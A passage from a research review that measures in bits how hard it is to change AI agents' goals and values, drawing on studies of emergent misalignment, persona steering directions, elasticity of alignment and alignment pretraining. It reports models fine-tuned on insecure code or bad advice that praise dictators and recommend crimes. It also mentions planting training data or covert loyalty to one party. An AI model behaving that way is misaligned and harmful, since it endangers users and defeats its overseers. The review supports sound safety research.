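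Both totals are upper bounds on the length of the change, not counting a little code to carry out the transplant. The transplanted weights were the ones that had changed most, and a different selection might work with fewer. The new values may not need 16 bits each. The positions are also partly predictable, because retraining on the same reward in five different sets of games changed many of the same weights. If the game and the training code don't count toward the length, a program that names the new reward and repeats the training might be shorter still.

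The 2-kilobyte figure doesn't include the computation needed to find the right 500 numbers. Finding them required training a donor for 50 million steps, 5% as long as the original training, and each new objective needed another donor. If the goal were separable, an editor who knew how the agent encoded its goals could write in a new one immediately. Choosing among the 12 objectives would take about 4 bits, plus the code to install the choice.

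The target set is also easy to qualify for, since it includes every agent that scores as well as the donor on the new reward, even agents that still want everything they wanted before. Most of the 12 objectives were things the original agent already did in ordinary play. When the agent received the transplanted weights for two objectives together, it mostly pursued both, which suggests that the transplants strengthened particular tendencies.

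The study interprets the result this way too, but calls it inconclusive. It describes the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" and no long-range planning that an editor could redirect. Training on coal, for instance, may only strengthen habits useful for getting coal. The study found no common set of weights that could hold any goal, only different sets tied to different objectives. These sets overlapped where the objectives needed similar skills, as with hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. The method could therefore make the agent do more of something it had already learned, but it is unclear how anyone would use it to install an arbitrary goal. The study suggests that agents built on language models may be easier to retarget, since their training text covers almost anything an editor might want.

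### Finding a goal and changing it

A model may have a goal that linear probes fail to detect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11 by 11 grids, linear probes identified only 39.1% of the squares correctly, while small neural networks identified 75.7%. The neural-network probes usually located the goal to within two squares, and other probes could predict the model's next few moves.

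Finding this information did not make it easy to change. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal was somewhere else. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing activations in a single layer, at points like those where the probes had worked, had no effect.

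Even a successful replacement would have changed only the model's belief about where the goal square was, and the model would still have been trying to reach it. In an earlier experiment, researchers studied a network trained to find cheese in a maze. They found eleven channels that track the cheese, and could steer the network by editing them. These edits also changed the network's belief about where the cheese was, and left its goal of reaching the cheese in place.

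An agent's plan can also change while its goal stays the same. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. They found that it represents, for each square, whether it will step there and from which direction. When they added its representation of "never stepping here" to squares on the shortest route, it took a longer route but was still solving the same puzzle. The study is good evidence that a network can learn to plan without a built-in planner.

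Researchers have had more success with agents that take a goal as an input. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that such agents head for places whose internal representation resembles that of the goal. When the researchers gave one patch of the environment the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured into it. When they gave a whole room the negative of the goal's representation, the agent went around the room. Changing the sign was enough to turn attraction into avoidance, much as in the toy agent, though here the designers had built in an input for the goal.

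A change in behaviour can also be misleading. Activation steering, a common way to alter what a language model does, adds a fixed set of numbers to its activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering with the changes that occur naturally when a model switches tasks. Steering worked only when it was much larger than the typical natural change, 26 times as large in one of the two cases studied and 77 times in the other. It seems to have pushed the models towards certain answers without recreating the state that normally produces them. Similarly, steering an agent into serving someone else may override its goal without removing it.

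In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when agents trained on one goal are retrained on another. They trained 108 small agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and retrained 96 of them to find a second object. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen together.

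The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a single score to each of 24 objects. For about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. A list of 24 numbers could therefore largely replace a table of 276 choices, and in description-based tests, such compression counts as a sign of a goal.

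After training on a second object, these agents still valued the colour and shape of the first, even when neither was part of the second goal. This suggests that they did not keep their goal in one replaceable part, since the second goal should then have overwritten the first. What they learned next also depended on what they already valued. For example, an agent that had learned to find a red diamond could already find a red cross by looking for red, so it learned to value the cross shape much less than it would have if the first object had not been red.

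## Measured lengths of changes to language models

Researchers can put an upper limit on the length of a change to a language model by writing a program that makes the change and counting its bits. Developers first pre-train a model to predict a vast amount of text, then shape its conduct in a much shorter post-training phase, for example by training it to follow instructions. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If this is right, a short program should be enough to turn a pre-trained model into a useful assistant.

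Zhou's team found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pre-trained model good at following instructions, and proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the hypothesis was never defined precisely enough to settle the dispute, and they restate it in terms of information, measured in bits.

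### Task complexity

A task, in their definition, consists of a set of inputs, a probability for each input and a rule that scores each answer. In GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a score of δ is

C(δ) = min { length of P : P scores at least δ }.

If the program may read a model's weights θ for free, this becomes

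C(δ|θ) = min { length of P : P, given θ, scores at least δ }.

The second quantity is almost the same as the length of a change where the present agent is the model and the target set is everything that scores at least δ. It differs only in that the program runs the model instead of printing a new one, which changes the length by a few bits.

C(δ) minus C(δ|θ) is the amount of information the model contains about the task. Nobody has a good estimate of this difference, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves the problems without any model. The restated hypothesis is therefore only that C(δ|θ) is small for many tasks where C(δ) is presumably large. No particular number of bits counts as small, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each length.

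### Three ways to write the program

Because C(δ|θ) is uncomputable, the team wrote many Python programs and measured their lengths and scores. The programs change the model's behaviour in three ways.

A data program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and then uses the model to answer the test questions. The team tried 8 to 32,768 examples, and whole datasets.

Adapter programs contain a small set of extra parameters that change what the model does while its original weights stay fixed. The usual kind is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Suppose a layer has a table of 5,120 by 5,120 weights, about 26 million in all. The smallest adapter, called rank 1, stores only 10,240 numbers for this table, 5,120 for the rows and 5,120 for the columns. Multiplying each row number by each column number gives a change to every weight in the table.

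Prompt programs put text in front of each question, such as a few solved examples or an explanation of the task, without changing the weights.

The team shortened the data and prompt programs by compressing the text in them with arithmetic coding, which uses the language model's own predictions. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token, with widths equal to the probabilities. It keeps the segment for the token that actually comes next, then divides that segment in the same way for the following token, and continues to the end of the text. If three tokens in a row have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the last segment is 1/64 wide, and identifying it takes about 6 bits. Anyone with the same model can use those bits to repeat the steps and recover the text.

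A text to which the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so more predictable text takes fewer bits. In the data programs, the model decodes each batch of examples just before training on it, so later batches take fewer bits if training on the earlier ones has made them more predictable.

Coding the examples this way also gives an estimate of how much the model has learned. Suppose the examples take 30 million bits to encode during training but would take only 26 million with the finished model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra 4 million bits behave like an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, relative to the range of networks that the same training procedure would produce. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure of the task-relevant information that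 training stores in the parameters. The measure is meant partly to distinguish training that brings out an ability the model already had from training that teaches a new one, since accuracy can improve in both cases.

### The lengths they found

The team tested three open-source models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion). The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and following simple rules such as "use only lowercase". BLEU, the translation score, measures how closely a translation matches a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. These results are for models that had only been through the first stage of training:

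| Model and task | Length of program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, mathematics | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, mathematics | 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, translation | 3,992 bits | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B, mathematics | 5 million bits | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B, following rules | 25 million bits | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3, mathematics | 50 billion bits | 58.4% |

Without these programs, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 on translation.

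Most of the bits in the shortest programs are ordinary code. The script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits without the prompt. If the 4,358-bit program was a prompt program, as most of the shortest programs were, its compressed prompt was 654 bits, or 82 bytes. On the same assumption, the translation prompt would have been 288 bits. Prompts this short can't contain much mathematics or French, so the models must already have had these abilities.

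The last row shows how loose an upper bound can be. Fifty billion bits is about the size of SmolLM3 at 16 bits per parameter, so the best program seems to have included a full set of new weights. As in the earlier comparison of weights with training data, a program that contained the data and repeated the training should be far shorter, here by a factor of more than a thousand.

The team also tried to shorten the programs by combining stored examples with a few trained numbers, but this gave no improvement. Perhaps the best programs were already close to the shortest possible, or perhaps this was the wrong way to combine the examples and numbers.

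Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in following rules. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits gave hardly any further improvement. Megabytes or gigabytes of information were no longer needed because the model already contained what was necessary. Part of the reason may be that post-training had included practice material for both tests. It had also used 150 to 180 gigabytes of data, which doesn't count towards a program's length when the program takes the post-trained model as given.

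Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest their measure could help judge whether it is safe to publish a model's weights. If having the weights barely shortens the program for a dangerous task, publishing them does little to make that task easier.

### What a test of values would have to score

Mathematics, translation and following rules are skills, and a model can improve at all of them without any change in its values. The definition of task complexity would also work for values, but with a different scoring rule. The inputs would have to be situations in which the best action under the old aims differs from the best action under the new ones, and an action would score 1 if it served the new aims best. The program would also have to leave the model's other abilities almost intact, or a model that had merely become incompetent might pass.

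Instruction-following makes such a test harder to interpret. The sentence "Serve Alice's interests above everyone else's" might compress to 50 to 100 bits, and a post-trained assistant might act on it faithfully. But the assistant may only be following its prompt, like the toy yes-man that obeys whoever speaks. To check whether its values have changed, the test could include a later message that withdraws the instruction. It could also include evidence that helping Alice would defeat the model's other aims, since a model that helps her only because it believes this serves those aims should then stop.

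The length of the program also depends on the required score. Raising Olmo3-32B's mathematics score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long as the one that got it to 72.2%. Both lengths are upper bounds, so the true ratio could be quite different. If values behave similarly, a rough change of aims could take a few hundred bits beyond the script, while one that held up in unusual situations could take millions.

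### Broad changes from narrow training

The nearest evidence on values comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

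Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. By this measure, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to 48 questions that the team had chosen in advance.

Others have produced similar changes in several models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

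The effect varies between experiments. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the version for a security course, which is the opposite of Betley's result. Nadaf also cites a study that mostly failed to reproduce emergent misalignment in models with public weights, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the phenomenon is.

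Emergent misalignment shows that the size of a dataset is a poor guide to how much training on it will change a model's behavior. The two versions of Betley's dataset are so similar that a short instruction turns one into the other, but in the original experiment only one made the model broadly misaligned. Nadaf trained the 14-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of bad and harmless material from four subjects. The bad material led to misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the harmless material.

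Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to make Qwen2.5-14B misaligned. If the adapter has 5,120 numbers for the rows and 5,120 for the columns, each stored in 16 bits, it takes up about 164,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. The model takes up about 28 gigabytes.

The same researchers found that models trained separately on different bad advice end up with nearly the same change in their activations. Nadaf checked this with three of Turner's models, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. On a scale where identical changes score 1, the changes in these models scored 0.90, while comparable random adapters scored 0.11.

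Soligo and colleagues (2026) argued that models don't learn the narrow lesson alone because training reaches the broad solution more easily. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other solutions by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run. They found no strong run that fitted the training data at least as well and behaved better on other questions. They may have missed one, since they tried only some of the possible schedules.

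One possible explanation is that the broad change is simpler to describe, as with the reward model that reversed its preferences after training on 1,000 pairs of answers. But this can only be part of the explanation, because training adjusts weights step by step and does not search for the shortest description.

It is also unclear how far these models' values have changed. The tests score answers to questions, and a model that gives terrible answers a fifth of the time may not have adopted a new goal that it would pursue in long tasks. The target set is very easy to reach because any harmful answer counts. A change that made a model serve one particular person would have to be more specific. People could also change a model's aims deliberately, by causing hardware faults, planting training data or training the model to be covertly loyal to one party. The number of bits involved would not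 show how hard such a change was to make or detect.

### Whether one direction means few bits

Researchers often describe emergent misalignment as movement along a single direction in a model's activations. Specifying a direction takes a long list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-14B, the main stream of activations has 5,120 numbers at each layer, so one direction takes about 82,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Keeping only the sign of each number would still take 5,120 bits. The change is shorter than this only if a few bits are enough to pick out the direction from the model, or from something else that the program that makes the change may read.

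Nadaf's experiments suggest that models do mark such directions. Nadaf had the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B generate answers, then ran each answer through the model twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The answer was the same in both runs, so the difference in activations came only from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted four main directions from these differences for each of four subjects, including code and sports. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

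Adding these directions to the activations of the original model made it misaligned. As their strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. Random directions of the same strength had no effect.

Four directions take about 330,000 bits per layer when written out in full. A program could instead repeat Nadaf's procedure. It would need 12 pairs of speaker descriptions and the code that extracts the directions, while the model could generate the answers. If each description compresses to 100 bits, all 24 take 2,400 bits, which is less than most of the scripts in the tests of task complexity. The program can be much shorter than the list of numbers because the model already distinguishes reckless people from cautious ones.

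Pre-training text seems to be one source of this distinction. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They gave the name "toxic persona" to the feature that was best at making the original model misaligned. This feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and also responded to prompts meant to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a different character.

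In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening one of these features could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. The team searched a million web documents for text connected to the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Nadaf's experiments started from a model that had already been through post-training, so they don't show which phase of training created the directions.

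The number of bits needed to pick out a feature again depends on what the program may read. If the program can read an autoencoder that lists 131,072 features, naming one takes 17 bits. An editor who also has to send the autoencoder needs about 21 billion bits, because it uses 5,120 numbers to detect each feature and another 5,120 to reproduce it, or about 1.3 billion numbers in total. The list of features also depends on more than the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues spent months trying to study the superficial alignment hypothesis with autoencoders, but gave up because training several on the same model produced very different features.

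Knowing a direction that causes misalignment does not always make the misalignment easy to remove. When Nadaf kept the four directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have stopped it from playing a bad character at all. Removing the directions from a finished model as it ran eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

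Nadaf also tried editing the weights of finished models, without success. One edit was meant to remove the directions, but when Nadaf extracted them again, about 97% remained, and steering at the same strength as before brought the behaviour back. This fits the idea that undoing a short change may take a longer one, at least for an editor who has only the changed model. Anyone who still has the original weights, or can detach the adapter, can undo the change immediately.

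Steering towards good behaviour has had more success. Vetter and colleagues adjusted single features to bring misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misaligned behaviour. In the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, steering with an honesty direction extracted before the bad training reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Here too, steering may override the bad behaviour without removing its cause.

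### How much information training supplies

Reinforcement learning can change a model using very little outside information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a Thinking Machines article by John Schulman, compares it with supervised training on worked examples. Every token of an example can provide information, so an example of several thousand tokens may provide thousands of bits. In the simplest reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt and receives one reward at the end, which provides roughly one bit.

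In one of the article's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information, and such adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, which on the same assumption supplied about 660 kilobytes.

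A reward of either 0 or 1 can supply at most one bit on average, and it supplies that much only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, each reward supplies an average of only 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always predictable. A graded reward with 256 possible values could supply up to 8 bits.

The attempts can be thousands of tokens long, but they add almost nothing to the length of the change, because a program that has the model and the random seed can generate them again. If the training is exactly repeatable, a program that also has the problems, the rewards and the training code can reproduce the trained model. The program could leave out the rewards if it had the 10,000 correct answers and checked each attempt itself.

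The same reasoning applies when developers train a model on human preferences. If people make 100,000 choices between pairs of answers that the model wrote, those choices supply at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. The program would also need the questions, but they don't show which answers people preferred. A full account of human values probably wouldn't fit into 12.5 kilobytes. But the model has already learned a great deal about people from text, so the choices only need to select and adjust what is there.

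Morris and colleagues showed that this kind of selection can improve a model by training very few numbers, at least in mathematics. An ordinary rank-1 adapter learns its directions from scratch. Their adapters instead used the directions along which the model's own weights already have the largest effect, mixed in ways that a random number generator had fixed in advance. Training set only how much of each mixture to add. Training 13 of these amounts raised the model's average on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%.

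The gain on GSM8K alone is harder to judge because the paper gives two different figures for the model's accuracy before training. According to the text, training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, a gain of 15 points, but a table shows a rise from 88.2% to 91.8%, less than 4 points.

Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs so few numbers because a reward separates what matters from what doesn't. A worked example contains its author's wording and other details as well as the method, and supervised training has to store all of it. With 13 numbers, supervised training reached only 83% on GSM8K. They also suggest that the model already contained the mathematical knowledge and training only had to change its style, for example by making its answers longer.

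Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5% of their best performance. Qwen models typically needed about a tenth as many as Llama models to perform equally well, possibly because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five. If values work the same way, training 13 numbers might be enough to move a model towards a character common in its training text, but probably not towards aims that the text never describes.

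## Whether further training undoes a change of values

Nadaf's attempts to edit misalignment out of finished models failed, which suggests that a change to a network can be harder to undo than to make. But in other experiments, a little further training reversed the effects of much more training. Whether these findings conflict depends on what counts as undoing a change.

### The length of the way back

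Let x be an agent before a change and y the agent after it. To describe both, one can describe x and add the program that turns x into y, or describe y and add the program that turns y into x. A theorem called the symmetry of information states that these two routes take almost the same number of bits:

K(x) + K(y|x) ≈ K(y) + K(x|y).

Moving the terms around gives

K(y|x) − K(x|y) ≈ K(y) − K(x).

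The error grows only with the logarithm of the lengths, so for agents of a billion bits it is a small multiple of 30 bits. A change is therefore longer than its reversal if it makes the agent more complex, and shorter if it makes the agent simpler. This is because the change has to supply the information that the new agent y has and the original agent x lacks, while the reversal has to supply the information that the change destroyed.

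Suppose the toy agent's 1,000 random scores take 8,000 bits to describe and the rest of the agent takes 50,000. An editor can set every score to 255 with three operations, or 24 bits. The new agent takes only about 50,000 bits to describe, but restoring the old one takes 8,024 because the editor has to send the whole table again. The two edits differ in length by 8,000 bits, as the equation requires. If the editor instead installs a new random table and keeps the old one in a backup file, the change takes over 8,000 bits, but reversing it takes only a few operations.

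The equation applies only when the target is one exact agent. Suppose an editor has set every score to 255 and now only wants the agent to like its old favourite outcome best again. Naming that outcome takes 10 bits, and a few operations can lower all the other scores. Any agent with that favourite will do, and some of these agents are very close to the changed one. No equation links the length of a change to the length of a return to similar behaviour, so both can be short. People who retrain a language model usually want similar behaviour rather than the exact old weights.

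### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that post-trained models tend to return to their pre-training distribution, the probabilities they gave to different texts after pre-training. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is the tendency of a pre-trained model to keep its original distribution. Rebound is the tendency of a post-trained model, when trained in the opposite direction, to return faster the further post-training has moved it.

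Under one formal definition, a model is elastic if a simple procedure can bring it close to its original state using far less data than post-training used. If the size of a change is measured by the amount of data it takes, then returning an elastic model to near its original state is a smaller change than post-training was.

Ji and colleagues explain this by treating a language model as a compressor of all its training data, much as arithmetic coding uses a model to compress text. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible responses that branches at every token. A model can store the tree only down to a certain depth, which grows with the model's size, and it gives common responses short codes. When the model compresses several datasets together, it uses the average of their probabilities, weighted by dataset size, so a small alignment dataset has little influence on the codes.

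The compression rate γ of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length. To compare datasets, the team uses a normalized compression rate,

log M − γ,

where M is the number of endpoints in the stored part of the tree. By this formula a higher number means better compression, although the paper describes a lower number as better.

Theorem 3.2 concerns a large pre-training dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ and an even smaller addition D₃. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. If g₁ and g₂ are the normalized rates of the first two datasets, then

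dg₂/dl = Θ(k × dg₁/dl).

As D₃ grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. The symbol Θ means that the factor k is accurate only up to a constant multiple.

Suppose pre-training used 10 trillion tokens and alignment used 1 billion, so that k is 10,000. If the new data change the fit to the pre-training text by 0.00001 bits per token, they change the fit to the alignment data by about 0.1 bits per token, ignoring the constant. The total change is 100 million bits for each dataset. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. The same force stretches the stiffer spring less.

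### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are far more common than the rest. The constant factor depends on this distribution's exponent, α, and reduces the ratio to roughly k/α². If α is 10 in the example, the alignment data change about 100 times as much as the pre-training data, instead of 10,000 times. Ji and colleagues say the choice of distribution is their theory's main limitation.

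A simpler argument, which doesn't assume a particular distribution, gives a different direction for the change. Before further training adds D₃, the model's averaged probabilities give D₁ and D₂ together the shortest possible code. A very small move away from that minimum leaves the total length almost unchanged, so if the code for one dataset gets longer, the code for the other must get shorter by almost the same amount. Per token, the code length for the alignment data does change k times as much as that for the pre-training data, but in the opposite direction.

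According to the theorem, both normalized rates rise instead. This seems to result from a mistake in the proof, where the calculation of the effect on the pre-training data drops a term as large as the ones it keeps.

If the new data resemble pre-training text, further training worsens the model's fit to the alignment data. If they resemble the alignment data, it improves that fit and worsens the fit to pre-training text. The compression argument is therefore a good reason to think that alignment is sensitive to new data, but it does not show that new data usually push a model back towards pre-training.

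Developers also train models in stages rather than on all the data at once. If a model compressed all the data jointly, a billion alignment tokens among 10 trillion others would hardly affect its answers. Post-training changes those answers a great deal, partly because it comes after pre-training and the model doesn't go back over the earlier text. Any later training has the same advantage over post-training. This could explain why alignment is fragile, without assuming any special pull towards the pre-training distribution.

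### The evidence for resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and BeaverTails (safe conversation). They saved a copy after each third of training and collected the copies' answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward alignment) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (inverse alignment).

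Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons. The size of the gap varied a lot:

| Model and dataset | Copies compared | Inverse loss | Forward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | Second and third | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama2-7B, Alpaca | First and third | 0.1666 | 0.2346 |
| Llama2-13B, BeaverTails | Second and third | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
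| Llama2-7B, TruthfulQA | Second and third | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

The results are strikingly consistent, but a lower loss doesn't mean that a change takes fewer bits. If earlier copies write more repetitive answers, almost any model will find their answers easier to predict. Loss is also an average per token, so the total also depends on how long the answers are. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the second row corresponds to 0.24 and 0.34 bits per token, or 240,000 and 340,000 bits for a million tokens of answers. If the earlier copy's answers were 50% longer, they would take 360,000 bits, more than the later copy's. The test also doesn't include a return to the pre-trained model, because all the copies had already had some fine-tuning.

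The rebound tests bear more directly on whether further training undoes a change of values. The team trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive examples were favourable film reviews in one task and safe answers in the other. Models that had seen more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower. The decline was steep initially and then levelled off.

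A model that starts higher has further to fall, so the faster decline alone is weak evidence of elasticity. The more surprising result is that these models ended up lower than the others. The comparison with springs doesn't explain this, since a pull towards a shared resting point would bring the models together but not reverse their order.

The effect grew with model size in Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pre-training in copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Elasticity also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter model, and when the team trained on negative examples before positive ones. The other models had at most 13 billion parameters, and none of the models is newer than 2024. Ji and colleagues say that cost prevented them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pre-training and alignment.

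Some later research builds on this explanation without testing it independently. For example, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses elasticity to argue that the fine-tuning examples most likely to make a model revert are those furthest from what the aligned model would predict.

### A pull that works in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced the rebound in newer models and explained it differently. They define a model's alignment score as the probability that it gives an aligned answer, and split the effect of each small training step into two forces. The driving force depends on whether the new data look more like the model's aligned answers or its other answers. The rebound force depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest version of the theory, it is

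(1 − a) × m − a × n,

where a is the chance of an aligned answer, n measures how narrow the model's aligned answers are, and m does the same for its other answers. Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is 1 if the next token is always the same, and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are aligned. If the model chooses between two tokens in its aligned answers and between ten in its other answers, the force is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.44, which lowers the score. If it also chooses between ten tokens in its aligned answers, the force is only −0.08. If only 10% of its answers are aligned and it chooses between ten tokens in both kinds, the force is +0.08, which raises the score.

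This version of the formula has no term for the pre-training data. It predicts that a model will move away from whichever kind of answer dominates, so a strongly misaligned model should be unstable too. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models to be misaligned and then trained them on harmless answers, and a few steps removed most of the bad behaviour. Nadaf's direct edits did not, perhaps because training, unlike those edits, can adjust everything that contributes to the behaviour.

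The team also tested the prediction about narrowness with four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on narrower sets were less safe to begin with. They also lost their safety faster in later training when compared at the same level of safety, even when that training used general instructions unrelated to safety. Varied examples take more bits to record than copies of a template, so here more bits went with a more stable change. The bits themselves are probably not the cause, because random spelling mistakes would add bits too.

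Another experiment shows that models can behave alike and still differ. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, reversed the training until the models' scores were about what they had been originally, and then repeated the first training. Models whose first training had been longer relearned the behaviour faster, even though all of them restarted from similar scores, so the first training had left an effect that the scores didn't capture. Elasticity alone does not explain this, since a model that had fully returned to its starting point would retain no effect of the first training.

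The theory covers supervised fine-tuning with limited data. The forces it describes are too complicated to measure directly in a large model, so the experiments test its general predictions but do not confirm the formula.

### Dispositions set in pre-training

If post-training is fragile because it comes late and uses little data, values that a model learns earlier might last longer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, and for others it was documents about AI systems that behave badly. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

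Before post-training, the model with no added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the good examples and 51% for the model with the bad ones. All the models then had the same post-training, first on about 4 billion tokens of conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model with the good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with no added documents.

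The good examples therefore had a lasting effect, but the bad ones did no lasting harm. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the one with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

It also mattered little whether the good examples came early. In one version, the team added them only in the last 1 billion tokens before post-training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout. If the amount of data determined how strongly it affected the model, a tenfold reduction should have made a much bigger difference.

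The post-training in this study also did little to counter the earlier values. Its safety data mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the scenarios tested deception and the pursuit of power. The post-training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, although such training is now common. The good examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

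*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) continued training models after post-training, on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Every model's values scores fell, but the models that had learned their values from the start of pre-training still scored highest. Learning values early gave no clear protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. The success rate on one jailbreak test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training into the chemistry data kept that rate at about 2% and restored most of the drop in values scores.

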